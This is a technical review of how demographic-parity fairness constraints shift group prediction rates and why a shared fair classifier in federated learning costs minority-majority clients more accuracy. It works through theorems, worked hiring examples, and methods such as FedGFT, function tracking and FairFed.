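In Theorem 3, Lei and colleagues extend their result to uncertain labels and arrive at the majority's base rate rather than the mean. The difference comes from the loss. Their classifier may randomise its predictions, and its loss for each person is the total variation distance between its prediction probabilities and that person's true label probabilities.

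If an applicant has a 30% chance of being suitable, the ideal classifier under this loss accepts them with probability 0.3. That decision would be wrong 42% of the time, whereas always rejecting them would be wrong 30% of the time. A company that wants few wrong decisions would therefore not use this loss. When labels are certain, the loss equals the ordinary error rate.

Theorem 3 also requires a condition on the features. For some function $\phi$ and every group $s$,

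$$\frac{P(x \mid y, s)}{P(x \mid s)} \;=\; \phi(x, y) .$$

By Bayes' rule, the left-hand side equals $P(y \mid x, s)/P(y \mid s)$. The condition therefore requires a given set of features to multiply the chance of each label by the same factor in every group.

With yes/no labels and different base rates, this condition is very restrictive. Suppose that a good reference doubles the chance of being suitable, from 0.30 to 0.60 for men and from 0.10 to 0.20 for women. The chance of being unsuitable is then multiplied by 0.57 for men but by 0.89 for women, which violates the condition. For features that occur in both groups, the condition holds only if the factor is 1, which means the features add no information about the label beyond what the group gives.

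The theorem's conclusion does not need the condition if the classifier can use the attribute freely. Suppose the common rate $q$ is above a group's base rate $b_s$. The classifier can move each member's true probability the same fraction of the way toward 1. No member's probability falls, so the group's average loss is exactly $q - b_s$, the smallest possible. For a group whose base rate is above $q$, the classifier moves the probabilities toward 0 instead. The total loss is again $\sum_s \pi_s |q - b_s|$, and the majority's base rate minimises it however informative the features are. The majority result therefore holds for uncertain labels in general, but only under total variation loss.

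Theorem 4 allows small violations of the condition. The ratio may differ between groups as long as it stays between two bounds, $\phi_L(x,y)$ and $\phi_U(x,y)$, whose average difference is at most $\epsilon/2$. The cap $\epsilon$ now applies to the average distance between each group's predictions and the overall predictions. The average distance from the majority's label distribution is then at most $2\epsilon\,(1 + 1/(2\delta))$, where $\delta$ is the majority's share minus one half. Lei and colleagues could not check the conditions of Theorems 3 and 4 on their datasets because the data have too many features.

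### Penalties on correlation and mutual information

Many fairness penalties use a general measure of dependence instead of the parity gap. Theorem 2 covers three such measures, with certain labels as in Theorem 1. Mutual information measures how much knowing the sensitive attribute reduces uncertainty about the prediction. Maximal correlation is the measure that the RFI penalty uses. Exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI) is the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution of prediction and attribute and the one they would have if they were independent.

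If training keeps one of these measures at or below $\epsilon$, the theorem bounds the average distance between the groups' predictions and the majority's labels, weighted by group share:

| Measure with cap $\epsilon$ | Bound on the average distance |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | $K\sqrt{2\epsilon/\log e}$ |
| ERMI | $K\max(\epsilon, \sqrt{\epsilon})$ |
| Maximal correlation | $K\max(r\epsilon, \sqrt{r\epsilon})$ |

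The factor $K = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{4\delta}$ is the same as in Theorem 1, and $r$ is one less than the number of groups or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. The bound for maximal correlation can be made tighter for two groups and yes/no labels. ERMI then equals the square of the correlation, so capping the correlation at $\epsilon$ gives a bound of $K\epsilon$.

Theorem 1 limits the distance for every group, while a limit on the average distance can still allow a large distance for a small group. For example, if the majority's positive rate is 0.30, the minority's is 0.28, and the minority is 5% of the population, Theorem 1 keeps every group within about 0.04 of the majority's base rate. The ERMI at these rates limits the average distance to about 0.01, which would still allow the minority to be 0.20 away.

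This weakness comes partly from the penalties. At similar positive rates, the same correlation allows a parity gap about 1.8 times as large for a group that makes up 5% of the data as for one that makes up 20%. A penalty with a weak guarantee can still produce a large shift. In the experiments on COMPAS and Adult, the RFI penalty moved the minority's rate almost all the way to the majority's.

Very small groups also make the gap hard to measure. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) measures it as the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, so a few people can determine the result. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records removed only 8 of 1,235 records from COMPAS and 30 of 20,000 from a census dataset. Among the remaining groups, the parity constraint narrowed the gap for all six models.

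### Classifiers that cannot see the attribute

An attribute-blind classifier has to reach parity through features that are more common in one group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the best correction is a weighted sum of the probabilities that a person belongs to each group. For parity between men and women, the classifier accepts a person with features $x$ when

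$$\eta(x) \;\ge\; \frac12 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{P(\text{man} \mid x)}{\pi_m} - \frac{P(\text{woman} \mid x)}{\pi_w}\right) .$$

If the features reveal a person's sex with certainty, the rule is the attribute-aware one. If they give no information about it, the bracket is zero and the cutoff stays at 0.5. With 80% men, the cutoff rises by $0.63\lambda$ for someone who is certainly a man and falls by $2.5\lambda$ for someone who is certainly a woman. For someone whose features make either sex equally likely, it falls by $0.94\lambda$, whatever their actual sex.

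Some individuals therefore get the correction meant for the other group. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) demonstrates this with 2,000 artificial hiring records. Past hiring depended only on work experience. Men had more experience, and women had longer hair. A classifier trained for parity without access to sex nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with much less.

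They found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections to simulate discrimination. The remaining features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Of the 43 applicants whom the fairness constraint moved to rejection, five were women whose other features resembled those of men. Divol and Gaucher prove more generally that, for squared loss, the best attribute-blind prediction relies on an estimate of the hidden attribute and can change the order of people within a group.

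The shift can also be incomplete when the other features only weakly predict the protected attribute. In the admissions data, the women's admission rate was 71.4% of the men's without a constraint, and the attribute-blind method could raise this only to 77.6%. Separate cutoffs for men and women raised it to about 100%, with accuracy less than one percentage point lower than the attribute-blind method's. Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for the same pair of group rates, an attribute-blind classifier is never more accurate than one with separate cutoffs.

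Parity can move both groups' rates in the same direction if the classifier is attribute-blind. The outcome depends on the data, and both groups can end up with fewer positive predictions. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) proves that the rates cannot move in the same direction with the best attribute-aware classifier, because parity either raises the cutoff for the group with the higher rate and lowers it for the other, or leaves both cutoffs unchanged.

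For example, suppose the company accepts 240 of 800 men and 20 of 200 women. Among those it accepts, 200 men and 10 women have the same features and a score of 0.52, and all other applicants have scores close to 0 or 1. An attribute-blind classifier can reach parity with the least loss of accuracy by rejecting all 210, which lowers the men's acceptance rate from 30% to 5% and the women's from 10% to 5%. An attribute-aware classifier would reject 160 of the 200 men and no women, leaving both groups at 10%.

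In one of Lipton and colleagues' results on public datasets, both groups' rates moved together in the opposite direction. On credit-default data, the rates of positive predictions rose from 10% and 12% to 21% and 25%, while accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. The parity ratio got slightly worse, so this looks like a failure of the training method rather than a consequence of achieving parity. On customer data with two groups of almost equal size, the higher rate fell from 30% to 19%, while the lower one rose only from 15% to 16%.

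Outcomes can also get worse for everyone in systems that are not classifiers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta built as part of a legal settlement to even out who sees certain ads. The system reduced differences between groups on the settlement's measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. An ad market works differently from a classifier, and the settlement's measures did not penalise a fall in total views.

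### When the recorded labels are wrong

Accuracy so far has meant agreement with the recorded labels. If those labels understate how many members of a group are suitable, the shift toward the majority can correct the error. Suppose 30% of men and 30% of women are truly suitable, but past recruiters marked two thirds of the suitable women, chosen at random, as unsuitable. The company's records then show the same rates as before, 30% for men and 10% for women.

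If the features identify suitable people perfectly, a suitable woman has a score of 1/3, because one in three suitable women has a positive label. Without parity, the classifier accepts no women. With 800 men and 200 women, parity lowers the women's cutoff below 1/3, and the classifier accepts exactly the 60 suitable women. All 60 decisions are right, but 40 of them are errors according to the recorded labels.

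With 200 men and 800 women, the same bias has the opposite effect. Accepting the 240 suitable women would add 80 recorded errors, while rejecting the 60 suitable men would add only 60, so the classifier with the fewest recorded errors rejects everyone.

In this simple setting, parity recovers the right decisions if the mislabelled group's share multiplied by the fraction of its suitable members with wrong labels is below one half. This product is 0.13 in the first case and 0.53 in the second. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) derives exact conditions for a broader setting, in which labels are also noisy and some members of the disadvantaged group are missing from the data. It assumes that the groups have equal true base rates and that the most accurate classifier on unbiased data satisfies parity. Where true base rates differ, parity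 can still introduce errors.

### Equalized odds

A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds even when base rates differ. An equalized-odds penalty is therefore zero for this classifier and does not push either group's rate to change. Hardt and colleagues point out that the criterion becomes easier to meet as a classifier becomes more accurate.

Lei and colleagues say their findings do not cover equalized odds. Their measures compare predictions with the sensitive attribute directly, whereas equalized odds requires a separate comparison for each true label. Their proof does not apply to equalized odds either, because it relies on parity to force every group toward the same distribution of predictions.

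When a classifier is imperfect, equalized odds still leaves different groups with different positive rates. Let $T$ be the common acceptance rate among suitable people and $F$ the common rate among unsuitable people. The parity gap is then

$$|b_0 - b_1|\,(T - F)$$

for any classifier with $T \ge F$. With base rates of 0.30 and 0.10, $T = 0.8$ and $F = 0.1$, the company accepts 31% of men and 17% of women. Both criteria hold together only if $T = F$, which means that suitable people are no more likely to be accepted than unsuitable ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion geometrically.

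Group size can matter again when labels are uncertain. Equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds, requires only that suitable people have the same acceptance rate in every group. In the formula Yang and colleagues use, the correction to a group's cutoff is inversely proportional to the number of suitable people in that group. The hiring example has 240 suitable men and 20 suitable women, so a small correction moves the women's cutoff about 12 times as far as the men's. The acceptance rate among suitable women may therefore change more than the rate among suitable men, though the two groups' overall positive rates need not become equal.

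The two criteria can differ greatly in how much they change a model. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, an equalized-odds constraint reduced the equalized-odds gap of one model by 64% on a student dataset, while a parity constraint reduced its parity gap by only 9%. The paper reports the reverse for a model trained on medical-expenditure data, where the parity constraint reduced the parity gap by 81% and the equalized-odds constraint reduced the equalized-odds gap by 12%.

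### Expected size of the shift

The numbers below use the hiring example, with 80% men and original positive rates of 0.30 for men and 0.10 for women. Except in the last two rows, the classifier is attribute-aware and must satisfy parity exactly.

| Condition | Expected shift | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Certain labels, one group above half | Complete: every group gets the majority's base rate | 0.30 |
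| Certain labels, no group above half | Toward the weighted median, which may be a smaller group's rate | Does not apply |
| Uncertain labels, equal score densities | Partial: the common rate is the share-weighted mean | 0.26 |
| Uncertain labels, majority four times as dense near the cutoff | Both groups move equally far | 0.20 |
| Uncertain labels, total variation loss | Complete if the original rates equal the base rates | 0.30 |
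| Equal positive rates without a penalty | None | Does not apply |
| Attribute-blind classifier | Depends on the features; both rates may rise or fall, or parity may be out of reach | No single value |
| Equalized odds instead of parity, certain labels | None | 0.30 and 0.10 |

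## Why one shared classifier costs some clients more than others

Enforcing parity causes errors in some groups but not others, and clients have different mixes of these groups. A client whose records come mostly from the federation's majority group gets few of these errors, while a client with mostly minority-group records gets many. The second client could avoid most of these errors by using its own fair classifier.

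### Agreement without parity, disagreement with it

Lei and colleagues state this result as Proposition 4.1 of *pFedFair*. They assume that all clients share one labelling rule, so applicants with the same features and sex have the same chance of a positive label at every client. Without a fairness requirement, the best policy at every client is therefore to accept everyone whose chance is above one half, and one global model can serve all clients.

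With parity, the best classifier also depends on the group shares. If the features and sex determine the label, the best common positive rate at a client is the base rate of the group that makes up more than half of its records, by the same median argument as for pooled data. Two clients with different majority groups then need different positive rates, which a shared classifier cannot provide.

Without a parity penalty, the branches agree in general only if the classifier takes sex as an input. Suppose some features are equally common among men and women, and applicants with these features have a 0.6 chance of being suitable if they are men and a 0.3 chance if they are women. Without sex as an input, the classifier must treat all these applicants alike. At a branch where five in six applicants are men, their average chance is 0.55, so it should accept them. At a branch where five in six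 are women, the average is 0.35, so it should reject them.

### A lower bound on the loss

The proof in the paper's appendix also gives a lower bound on the loss, summed over clients. Relative to each client's own best fair classifier, the bound is

$$\sum_k \big[L_k(f) - L_k(f_k)\big] \;\ge\; \sum_{k \in M} (2\pi_k - 1)\,\mathrm{TV}\!\left(P_{Y \mid S=0},\; P_{Y \mid S=1}\right) .$$

Here $f$ is the best shared classifier that satisfies parity, $f_k$ is the best one for client $k$ alone, and $L_k$ is the error rate at client $k$. $M$ is the set of minority clients, and $\pi_k$ is the share of client $k$'s records that come from its own majority group. For yes/no labels, the total variation distance is the difference between the two base rates, $|b_0 - b_1|$.

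With two groups, the bound follows from the error formula for a common rate:

1. Client $k$'s own best fair classifier gives everyone the base rate of the client's majority group. Its errors all fall on the other group, so its error rate is $(1-\pi_k)\,|b_0 - b_1|$.
2. The shared classifier gives everyone the base rate of the federation's majority group. At a minority client, the errors all fall on the client's own majority, so the error rate is $\pi_k\,|b_0 - b_1|$.
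3. The difference is $(2\pi_k - 1)\,|b_0 - b_1|$. At every other client the two classifiers use the same rate, so the difference is zero.

In this case the loss equals the bound. With more groups, the distance is between the client's majority group and the federation's majority group. The client's other groups may then gain from the shared rate, but each by at most that distance, so the loss is never smaller than the bound and can be larger.

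The formula in the main text of *pFedFair* differs from this one in two places, and both look like slips. Its first factor uses the share of the wrong group, which is less than half at a minority client with two groups, so the factor is negative. The formula also puts the absolute value outside the sum over labels. The differences between two probability distributions sum to zero, so the bound would be zero whatever the base rates. The last line of the appendix proof repeats the second slip, but the line before it uses the total variation distance.

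The bound also assumes that each group's base rate is the same at all clients. A shared labelling rule does not guarantee this. For example, if applicants are suitable exactly when they hold a certain certificate, 30% of the men might be suitable at one branch and 10% at another. The proof further requires that parity holds at every client and that the shared classifier has the same positive rate across clients. Under a shared labelling rule, the base rates agree if the men's features have the same distribution at every client and so do the women's. Any shared classifier that satisfies parity then has the same positive rate at every client too.

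The loss depends heavily on how lopsided the minority client is. With base rates of 0.30 and 0.10, it is:

| Share of the client's own majority group | Loss from sharing the classifier |
|---|---|
| 55% | 2 points |
| 70% | 8 points |
| 83% | 13 points |
| 100% | 20 points |

A client with groups of nearly equal size loses little accuracy, because its accuracy is almost the same at either of the two rates. A client with only one group loses the most. It has no second group to compare, so it satisfies parity trivially and its own classifier could predict every label correctly.

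### Five branches

For example, the *pFedFair* split of Adult gives client 1 2,000 men and 400 women, and gives clients 2 to 5 400 men and 2,000 women each. Suppose that 30% of men and 10% of women are suitable at every client, and that the features and sex determine who is suitable. The shared classifier then accepts 10% of men and 10% of women, because women are the majority group overall.

| | Client 1 | Each of clients 2–5 |
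|---|---|---|
| Suitable men | 600 of 2,000 | 120 of 400 |
| Suitable women | 40 of 400 | 200 of 2,000 |
| Suitable men rejected by the shared classifier | 400 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions about women | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate, shared classifier | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| Error rate, own best fair classifier | 0.033 | 0.033 |

With its own fair classifier, client 1 would accept 30% of each group. Its only errors would be the 80 unsuitable women it accepted. The other four clients would still choose 10%, so they lose nothing by sharing a classifier.

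Parity alone therefore raises the error rate from zero to 0.033 at every client, and sharing one classifier adds 0.133 only at client 1. The 0.133 equals the bound, $(2 \times 0.833 - 1) \times 0.20$. With the actual base rates on Adult, 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, the bound would be 0.131.

Men have the same error rate, 20%, at all five clients. Client 1 does worse because it has more men. It holds a fifth of the federation's records but makes 400 of the federation's 720 wrong decisions. The federation's overall error rate of 0.06 obscures client 1's rate of 0.167. Client 1 also makes only 240 offers under the shared classifier, compared with 720 under its own.

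A client's loss also depends on which other clients take part. If four more branches with client 1's mix joined, men would become the majority group and the shared rate would be 0.30. Client 1 would then lose nothing and clients 2 to 5 would each lose 13 points, even though none of these five clients' data had changed.

A branch in client 1's position might do better outside the federation. But a model trained on 2,400 records is usually less accurate than one trained on 12,000, and the calculation above ignores this. *Benefits of the Federation* (Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2025) investigates the conditions under which clients gain from joining.

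### The same branches with uncertain labels

When labels are uncertain, the gap between the clients narrows. Suppose again that every 0.01 of score contains one percent of each group, and that without a penalty the classifier would accept 30% of men and 10% of women. The best common rate is then the mean of these two rates, weighted by each group's share. This is 26.7% for client 1 alone, 13.3% for each of the others, and 16% for the whole federation.

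| | Client 1 | Each of clients 2–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error added by parity, own best common rate | 0.56 points | 0.56 points |
| Error added by parity, shared rate of 0.16 | 1.69 points | 0.63 points |
| Loss from sharing | 1.14 points | 0.07 points |

All five clients now lose something by sharing, but client 1 loses 16 times as much as any other. The shared rate is the average of the rates the five clients would choose for themselves, so client 1's rate is four times as far from it as the others'. The loss grows with the square of that distance.

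The loss at client 1 is also much smaller than the 13 points it loses with certain labels. It could be larger in practice, because the trained models in the pooled experiments moved closer to the majority's rate than this calculation predicts. If the shared rate ended at the women's rate of 0.10, client 1 would lose 2.8 points.

### Client weights can choose the majority group

The choice of client weights can change which group is the majority, so it can also change which clients bear the loss. Suppose one client has 10,000 records, 80% from group A, and four other clients have 500 records each, 20% from group A. The base rates are 0.30 for group A and 0.10 for group B, and the labels are certain.

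| Weights | Group A's share of the weight | Shared rate | Error, large client | Error, each small client | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of records | 70% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 720 |
| Equal for every client | 32% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1,680 |

Every client could have an error rate of 0.04 with its own fair classifier. Weighting clients by their number of records produces fewer wrong decisions in total, while weighting them equally lowers the average of the five error rates from 0.136 to 0.064. The better choice depends on whether the federation exists to serve individual people or the participating organisations.

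Under any weighting, at least one kind of client bears a loss. Group A has more than half of the weight exactly when the large client does. As the large client's weight passes one half, the shared rate jumps from 0.10 to 0.30 and the loss moves from the large client to the small ones. At exactly one half, a compromise such as 0.20 would not increase the weighted error, but it would leave all five clients with an error rate of 0.10.

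### When local and global parity agree

Proposition 4.1 concerns parity at every client, but many methods aim for parity across the whole federation. The two criteria are equivalent when each group has the same distribution of features at every client. Any shared classifier then accepts the same share of men at every client, and likewise for women. The gap between the two acceptance rates is therefore the same at each client and in the combined data, however much the mix of men and women varies. In the five-branch example, the company's choice of criterion makes no difference, so Client 1 has the same loss under both.

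When the features differ within a group, either kind of parity can hold without the other. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of one case, using a college whose two departments act as clients. The table also includes an example of the opposite case, using two branches of a company.

| | Women accepted | Men accepted | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
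| Department A | 18 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| Department B | 8 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 0 |
| Both departments | 26 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 0.48 |
| Branch A | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.20 |
| Branch B | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.20 |
| Both branches | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0 |

Each department treats men and women alike, but most women apply to the department that rejects most of its applicants. At the company, the two branches favour opposite sexes, so the differences cancel in the combined figures.

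The disagreement can be almost as large as possible. Wang and colleagues prove that local gaps of zero can go with a global gap arbitrarily close to 1, and the reverse. They also prove that the global gap is at most $\alpha + \beta$ if no local gap exceeds $\alpha$, where

$$\beta \;=\; \max_k \left|\frac{d}{b}\cdot\frac{b_k}{d_k} - 1\right| .$$

In this formula $b_k$ and $d_k$ are the two groups' shares at client $k$, and $b$ and $d$ are their shares in the federation. If the federation is half women and every client has between 48% and 52%, then $\beta$ is 0.083, and parity at every client keeps the global gap below about 8 points. For the two departments $\beta$ is 8, which does not limit the gap, because a gap cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only when clients have nearly the same mix of the two groups.

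According to another of their theorems, global parity holds under every weighting of the clients only if both groups have the same positive rate at all clients. This is correct when clients have different mixes of the two groups. But if two branches each have equal numbers of men and women, one can accept 20% of each sex and the other 80%, and parity still holds under any weighting.

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, describe the same disagreement with information theory. They measure global disparity as the mutual information between prediction and sex, and local disparity as the mutual information that remains once the client is known. Each has two parts, one of which they share:

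- Unique disparity counts toward both. It is the only kind present when, for example, a lender approves only men at every client and all clients have the same mix.
- Redundant disparity counts only toward the global measure. It arises when the client's identity already reveals what the prediction reveals about a person's sex, as in the two departments.
- Masked disparity counts only toward the local measure. It appears only when one looks at prediction and client together, as in the two branches.

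Removing local disparity also removes global disparity if and only if there is no redundant part, which is guaranteed when all clients have the same mix of men and women. Local disparity is guaranteed not to exceed global disparity if and only if there is no masked part.

These conditions are easy to confuse with the one for Proposition 4.1. *Friends in Unexpected Places* (2024) describes how a model that is fair across a state can be unfair at a single hospital whose demographics differ from the state's. With a shared classifier, different shares of men and women are not enough to cause this. The features of the men, or of the women, must also differ between hospitals. Different shares are enough, though, to make a shared fair classifier less accurate at one hospital than at another.

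### Separate classifiers and global parity

If every branch used its own best fair classifier, client 1's extra loss would disappear, but so would global parity. Client 1 would accept 30% of its applicants and the others 10%. Men and women are distributed differently across the high-rate and low-rate branches, so the company would accept 21% of men and 11% of women overall.

Requiring global parity as well brings the loss back. Client 1 has 2,000 of the 3,600 men, so its rate has a weight of 56% in the men's overall average, but only 5% in the women's. If each client has a single rate for both sexes, these two averages can be equal only when client 1 has the same rate as the other clients, which means the separate classifiers have to behave like the shared one.

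| Requirement | Error, client 1 | Error, clients 2–5 | Global parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parity | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One shared classifier with parity | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Separate classifiers with local parity | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| Separate classifiers with local and global parity | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0 |

If global parity were the only requirement, separate classifiers could shift some of the errors between branches, but at least 720 decisions would still be wrong. Client 1's error rate could fall to 0.10 without raising that total, but only if the other four branches rejected all 480 of their suitable men. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for finding the minimum accuracy that a federation must give up to reach chosen levels of local and global fairness.

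### FedGFT

A server that wants global parity cannot simply average the clients' parity gaps, since the gaps in the two departments average zero and the college's gap is 0.48. Wang and colleagues solve this with a training method called FedGFT. They write the global gap as the absolute value of a weighted average of contributions, one from each client:

$$F_k \;=\; \frac{P_k(\hat Y = 1,\, S = 0)}{P(S=0)} \;-\; \frac{P_k(\hat Y = 1,\, S = 1)}{P(S=1)} .$$

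The numerators come from client $k$'s own data and the denominators from the whole federation. In the five-branch example, if men are group 0 and the model accepts 30% of men and 10% of women, client 1 contributes 0.81 and each of the other clients contributes 0.05. These contributions average 0.20, which is the global gap. None of them is a client's local parity gap, which is 0.20 at every client.

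In each round, the server uses the previous model's contributions to work out which group has the higher rate. Each client then adds its own contribution to its loss, with a sign that pushes the global gap toward zero. The clients share only summary statistics. Averaging their updates gives the correct gradient step for the penalised loss on the combined data. Wang and colleagues suggest using the model's scores instead of yes/no decisions to obtain a gradient. The method also works for clients that have members of only one group and therefore no local gap.

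FedGFT therefore approximates the classifier a single organisation would get by pooling all the records and adding a parity penalty. In the five-branch example, that classifier accepts 10% of everyone and has an error rate of 0.167 at client 1. A better optimiser would not help client 1, because the classifier that minimises the objective makes those errors. FedGFT also weights clients by their number of records, so a small branch with an unusual mix has little influence on the shared rate.

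FedGFT reduced the global parity gap in experiments by Wang and colleagues, who split three datasets among ten clients and repeated each run 20 times. In the most uneven split of Adult, with race as the sensitive attribute, the gap was 2.9 points with FedAvg and 0.8 with FedGFT, and accuracy was 79.8% and 80.0%. On CelebA, the gap fell from 14.7 to 8.1 points, and accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.9%.

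All of these figures are for the whole federation. If the ten clients were equally large, the 2.5-point fall on CelebA could be a loss of 2.5 points at every client or 25 points at one. The splits varied the labels as well as the groups, so base rates differed between clients, and the bound in Proposition 4.1 does not apply and cannot be used to tell which happened.

### Function tracking

The score-based version of FedGFT equalises the groups' average scores, which can leave their positive rates unequal. Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025), in *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking*, penalise differences between the groups' entire score distributions. They prove that no such penalty on the combined data can always equal the weighted sum of the same penalty at each client. This is consistent with the result for FedGFT, because each client's contribution there can be positive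 or negative and uses federation-wide group shares.

Their penalty is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar scores are within each group with how similar they are between groups. Training works as follows:

1. Before training, the server collects the number of people from each group at each client.
2. At the start of a round, it collects a small sample of the current model's scores for each group across all clients. In the experiments on real data, 100 scores per group were enough.
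3. It sends these scores to the participating clients along with the model.
4. Each client compares its own scores with the samples, adds the result to its loss and trains for several steps.
5. The server averages the updated models and draws new samples.

The samples become slightly out of date during the local steps, which biases the gradient. Drawing fresh samples every round keeps this bias from accumulating.

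One of their tests shows how much the choice between local and global parity can matter. It has ten clients, each with equal numbers from two groups. At half of the clients, nearly everyone in the first group has a positive label and nearly everyone in the second has a negative one. At the other half, the labels are reversed. A perfect classifier satisfies global parity because the differences cancel across clients, but it has a local gap of almost 1 at every client. As the penalty grew, function tracking kept its accuracy, while penalising each client's own gap lowered accuracy considerably. On COMPAS, with three clients divided by age, the local penalty also greatly reduced accuracy in bringing the global gap below 0.1, whereas function tracking stayed close to the accuracy of training on pooled data down to a gap of about 0.05.

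Global parity clearly reduces performance less in that artificial test. But the clients all have the same mix of groups, so none is a minority client and the loss described in Proposition 4.1 cannot arise.

Rychener and colleagues recommend choosing the criterion case by case. They suggest parity at each company when companies train a shared model to rank job applicants, and global parity when banks want to avoid discrimination across the population. They also describe a third criterion, client fairness, which requires the same distribution of predictions at every client.

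The shared classifier in the five-branch example satisfies all three criteria. It accepts 10% of men and 10% of women at every branch. Client 1 still has five times the error rate of the others, because none of the criteria refers to the true labels.

### FairFed

A server can also change the clients' weights during training. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, let each client reduce bias on its own data by any method it likes, and adjust how much each client's update counts. Training starts with weights proportional to the number of records. In every round, each client computes $\Delta_k$, the absolute difference between the global model's fairness gap on its own data and the gap on everyone's data. The weight $\omega_k$ then changes to

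$$\omega_k \;-\; \beta\Big(\Delta_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i\Big) ,$$

and the server rescales the weights to add up to one. $K$ is the number of clients, and $\beta$ controls the size of the adjustment. Clients whose gap resembles the global gap gain weight, and clients with an unusual gap lose it.

The adjustment has no effect in the five-branch example because each group has the same positive rate at every client. Every local gap therefore equals the global gap, and every $\Delta_k$ is zero. The weights stay at 20% each, and client 1 keeps its error rate of 0.167.

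If features differ between clients, the weights do change, but the changes have little to do with any client's accuracy. Suppose that during training the model accepts 20% of men at every client, 20% of women at client 1 and 10% of women elsewhere. Client 1 is the only client with parity, but the global gap is 0.095, so client 1's gap of 0 is the furthest from it. With $\beta = 1$, client 1's weight falls from 20% to 12.8% in one round.

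Suppose instead that the model accepts 10% of women everywhere, 28% of men at client 1 and 10% of men elsewhere. Client 1 now has the largest local gap, 0.18. Because it also has most of the men, it raises the global gap to 0.10. Its local gap is then 0.08 from the global gap, while the other clients, which have no local gap, are 0.10 away, so its weight rises to 21.6%. Many more such rounds could raise its weight above 50%. Men would then determine the shared rate, and the other four clients would bear the loss instead.

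Accuracy enters the formula only when a client's gap is undefined, for example because the client has members of only one group. $\Delta_k$ is then the difference between the client's accuracy and the federation's. Suppose all 2,400 applicants at client 1 were men. Under the shared rate of 0.10, its accuracy would be 80%, compared with 93% for the federation. The rule would cut its weight from 20% to 9.3% in one round, even though the model is least accurate for that client.

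FairFed improves equal opportunity, the criterion Ezzeldin and colleagues tuned it for. In their most uneven split of Adult, FairFed with local reweighting of the training records reduced the equal-opportunity gap from 0.174 to 0.017, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. The parity gap, which they did not tune for, fell only from 0.176 to 0.116. These results, like those for FedGFT and function tracking, cover the whole federation, so a large loss at one client could go unnoticed.

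## Measured losses at minority clients under a fairness penalty

Testing the effect directly requires accuracy figures for individual clients. Lei and colleagues published such figures in 2024 for global models trained with a parity penalty, and *pFedFair* reported more in 2025. The 2024 results on the Adult dataset show a clear loss at the minority client. The *pFedFair* results are weaker and partly inconsistent with the paper's text.

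### Four clients on Adult

Lei and colleagues gave each of four clients 3,000 training records from the Adult dataset. They describe client 1's records as 80% women and the other three clients' as 80% men. They also assigned 750 test records, apparently to each client, in the same proportions.

Global models were trained with plain FedAvg and with two penalties, the kernel density penalty (KDE) and FACL, which is based on maximal correlation. Each client also trained models on only its own records, with and without the penalties. The table gives accuracy, with the parity gap in brackets.

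| Training | Client 1 | Clients 2–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, no penalty | 82.5% (0.208) | 90.3% (0.206) |
| Federated, KDE | 74.8% (0.022) | 89.9% (0.029) |
| Federated, FACL | 74.5% (0.014) | 89.7% (0.031) |
| Alone, no penalty | 81.6% (0.203) | 89.0% (0.246) |
| Alone, KDE | 79.0% (0.032) | 88.2% (0.014) |
| Alone, FACL | 79.1% (0.025) | 88.6% (0.017) |

The KDE penalty lowered the global model's accuracy by 7.7 points at client 1 and by 0.4 points at the other three clients. With FACL, the losses were 8.0 and 0.6 points. The KDE penalty's average loss over the four clients was 2.2 points, but 87% of it came from client 1.

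Enforcing parity with the KDE penalty lowered client 1's accuracy by 2.6 points even when the client trained alone, so that part of its accuracy loss does not come from federation. The other 5.1 points are the additional loss from sharing a fair classifier. At clients 2–4, the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.8 points in local training and 0.4 points in the federation, so sharing did not increase their loss.

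Client 1's own fair model was 4.2 points more accurate than the shared one, which supports the paper's claim that the minority client does better alone. The two models have similar parity gaps, so their accuracies are reasonably comparable. The shared model's gap is 0.01 smaller, but widening it by that much would change only 1% of one group's predictions and could raise the model's accuracy by less than a point.

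Lei and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. If client 1 has 750 test records, each of its accuracies has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone. The difference in accuracy between two models then has a standard error of about 2 points if their mistakes are unrelated, and less if they misclassify many of the same people. The 7.7-point loss is too large to be sampling error, but the 4.2-point advantage of training alone is only about two standard errors. FACL has a similar advantage of 4.6 points, but this was presumably measured on the same test records, so it adds little independent support. Variation between training runs would add to this uncertainty.

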